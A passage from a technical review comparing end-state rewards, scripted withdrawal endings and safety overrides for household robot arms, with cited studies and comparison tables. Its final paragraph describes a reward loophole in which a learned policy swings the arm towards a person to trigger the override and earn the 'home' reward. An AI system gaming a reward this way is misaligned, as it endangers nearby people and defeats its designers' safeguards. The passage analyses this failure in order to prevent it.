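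*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained with a suitable filter, which overrides unsafe actions, can reach the same final performance as one trained with the safety limits in mind. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to two competing robots. Their proof requires a *perfect* filter, one that always chooses a safe action and never alters an action that was already safe. They also tested a learned filter on four-legged robots in a game of touchdown, using it in both training and play. These robots won more simulated matches than those trained with eight other safety methods. A shield that assumes the worst about people's movements is not perfect in this sense, because it often stops the arm when the person would have stayed out of the way.

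### How the methods compare

None of these experiments compares an end-state reward with a hand-written controller on the same task. The table lists the main differences, which follow from how the methods work.

| | End-state reward | Scripted ending | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | None, only measured success rates | A known final posture, if the path is clear | A safe stop, if the assumptions hold |
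| Required knowledge | Realistic training scenes | A stored posture and the positions of obstacles | Braking limits, and limits on how people and objects move |
| Success detector | In training, and a policy that can tell when it is done | In use | Not needed |
| Effect before success | Can change how the robot does the task | None, unless it runs in training | Blocks unsafe actions and can cause reliance |
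| Main cost | Tuning and retraining | Programming and planning for each workspace | Modelling, verification and reliable sensors |

The override has the strongest guarantee, but it guarantees only that the robot stops, not that its arm is withdrawn and its gripper empty. A scripted ending controls the final posture more directly, and an engineer can inspect its path before anyone stands near the robot. An end-state reward provides neither a guaranteed stop nor a path that can be inspected in advance. The household policy for closing a fridge showed that even a robot that has learned to return to rest may not stay there safely.

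A proof also holds only if its assumptions do. Thumm and Althoff's shield requires the position of the person's joints to within a fixed error, for example from a motion-capture system. It also assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly, though they point to a method that allows for deviations. A suddenly swung hand can move faster than the assumed 2 metres per second, and the measurements may miss a child behind a sofa. Learned policies have assumptions too, but nobody has written them down. A policy may depend on the shelves in its training scenes, and the designer finds this out only when the robot encounters a different shelf.

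### Crowded surroundings

A fixed withdrawal path is of little use if an object blocks it, so a scripted ending in a cluttered room needs a planner and an up-to-date map. In the household comparison of learned and planned picking, the planner did worse in familiar settings but better with unfamiliar furniture. If the same holds for withdrawal, a learned retreat should work better in rooms where the robot trained, and a planned one in rooms that are new to the robot.

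Spalter, Roberts and Hiatt (2024), in *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, tested a hand-written correction for avoiding obstacles that were absent from training. After a simulated arm had learned to carry an object to the far end of a table, they placed a new block in one of three positions. The correcting program takes the policy's next target, plans a short path towards it that stays at least 1.5 centimetres from every obstacle, and carries out about half of it before getting a new target from the policy. If the arm is already too close to something, the program uses a stored safe position instead.

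| Position of the new block | Collisions, policy alone | Collisions, corrected | Task success, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the way | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| Partly in the way | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Further away | 32% | 0% | 100% |

The policy alone always reached its target, even when it hit the block. When the block was directly in the way, the corrected arm sometimes struggled to get around it because the policy kept setting targets on the far side. An arm using this kind of correction to withdraw could likewise get stuck against an obstacle partway to its home position. The block also stood still and the program had its position, so the test does not cover people or objects that the cameras have missed.

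### Mistaken success, hurry and cost

A scripted ending makes the success detector more important, because a false positive can trigger the script and make the gripper drop whatever it is holding. The designer can add a check, such as whether the cup's weight still registers at the wrist, or write two endings and a rule for selecting between them. An override does not depend on the success detector, so it still works when the detector is wrong and is a useful backup for both of the other methods. However, it will not stop the arm from dropping the cup unless someone has written a rule against that.

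When a script handles the ending, the policy trains on the task reward alone, so before success it has no incentive to hurry towards a bonus, stay in its home position or let go early, as policies with an end-state reward sometimes do. But it also has no incentive to finish in a posture from which the script can move the arm safely. The robot may finish with its elbow wedged behind a shelf support, where the script's stored path would take the arm through the shelf.

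The effort an override takes depends partly on how much of it runs during training. With a penalty weight of 1, the drone's filter made each simulated training step about five times slower, increasing it from 2.3 to 11.6 milliseconds. But the filtered policy needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200, which recovered some of the time. The simulation for the real drone was already slower, and the filter made each of its steps only about 13% longer. A scripted ending that runs only after training adds no training time, but someone has to program it. *ENPIRE* suggests that coding agents can now do much of this programming, given the right tools and some human checking. An end-state reward needs the least new code, often a few lines, but every change to its weights requires another training run and a new search for side effects.

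For a fixed arm in a workspace that seldom changes, a scripted ending with an override is probably the better choice. A learned withdrawal is easier to justify when the movement depends on delicate contact, as when a robot slides its arms out from behind a seated person. A stored path cannot respond if the person slips, and a planner that only avoids contact cannot start because the arms are already touching the person.

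### Using the methods together

The simplest combination is to train the policy with an end-state reward and run an override throughout the task, including the withdrawal. The reward teaches the robot where to go, and the override stops it if someone steps into its path. The override should also be able to interrupt a scripted ending.

A designer can also split the withdrawal between a learned policy and a script. The policy learns to release the object and move the hand clear of the shelf, and the script then takes the arm home. The end-state reward only has to favor states from which the script works reliably, rather than specify a complete posture, much as each household skill ended where the next one could begin. An engineer can find those states by running the script from thousands of simulated postures, as Sun and colleagues did to test their humanoid's fallback.

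If the script runs during training, the policy can learn to account for its effects. Suppose that reaching deep into the shelf places the cup successfully 98% of the time, but the script then knocks the cup over after one in five of those placements. A shallower placement succeeds 95% of the time and always leaves the script a clear path. If training episodes end at placement, the policy learns the deep placement, and the cup is still standing after the withdrawal in only 78% of attempts. If the reward comes after the script has finished, and only if the cup is still in place, the policy learns the shallow placement, and the cup is still standing in 95% of attempts. The drone experiments support this, since policies did better with the filter if they had trained with it.

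Combining an end-state reward with an override can also create a loophole. If the override brings the arm home instead of just stopping it, and the policy is rewarded when the arm is home, the policy can earn that reward by triggering the override. After placing the cup, it might learn to swing the arm towards a person so that the override brings the arm home. The program that computes the reward should therefore withhold it when the override, not the policy, has brought the arm home. The program can also subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the intervention, but if the penalty is too large, the policy may learn to avoid places where people are, even when the task is there.
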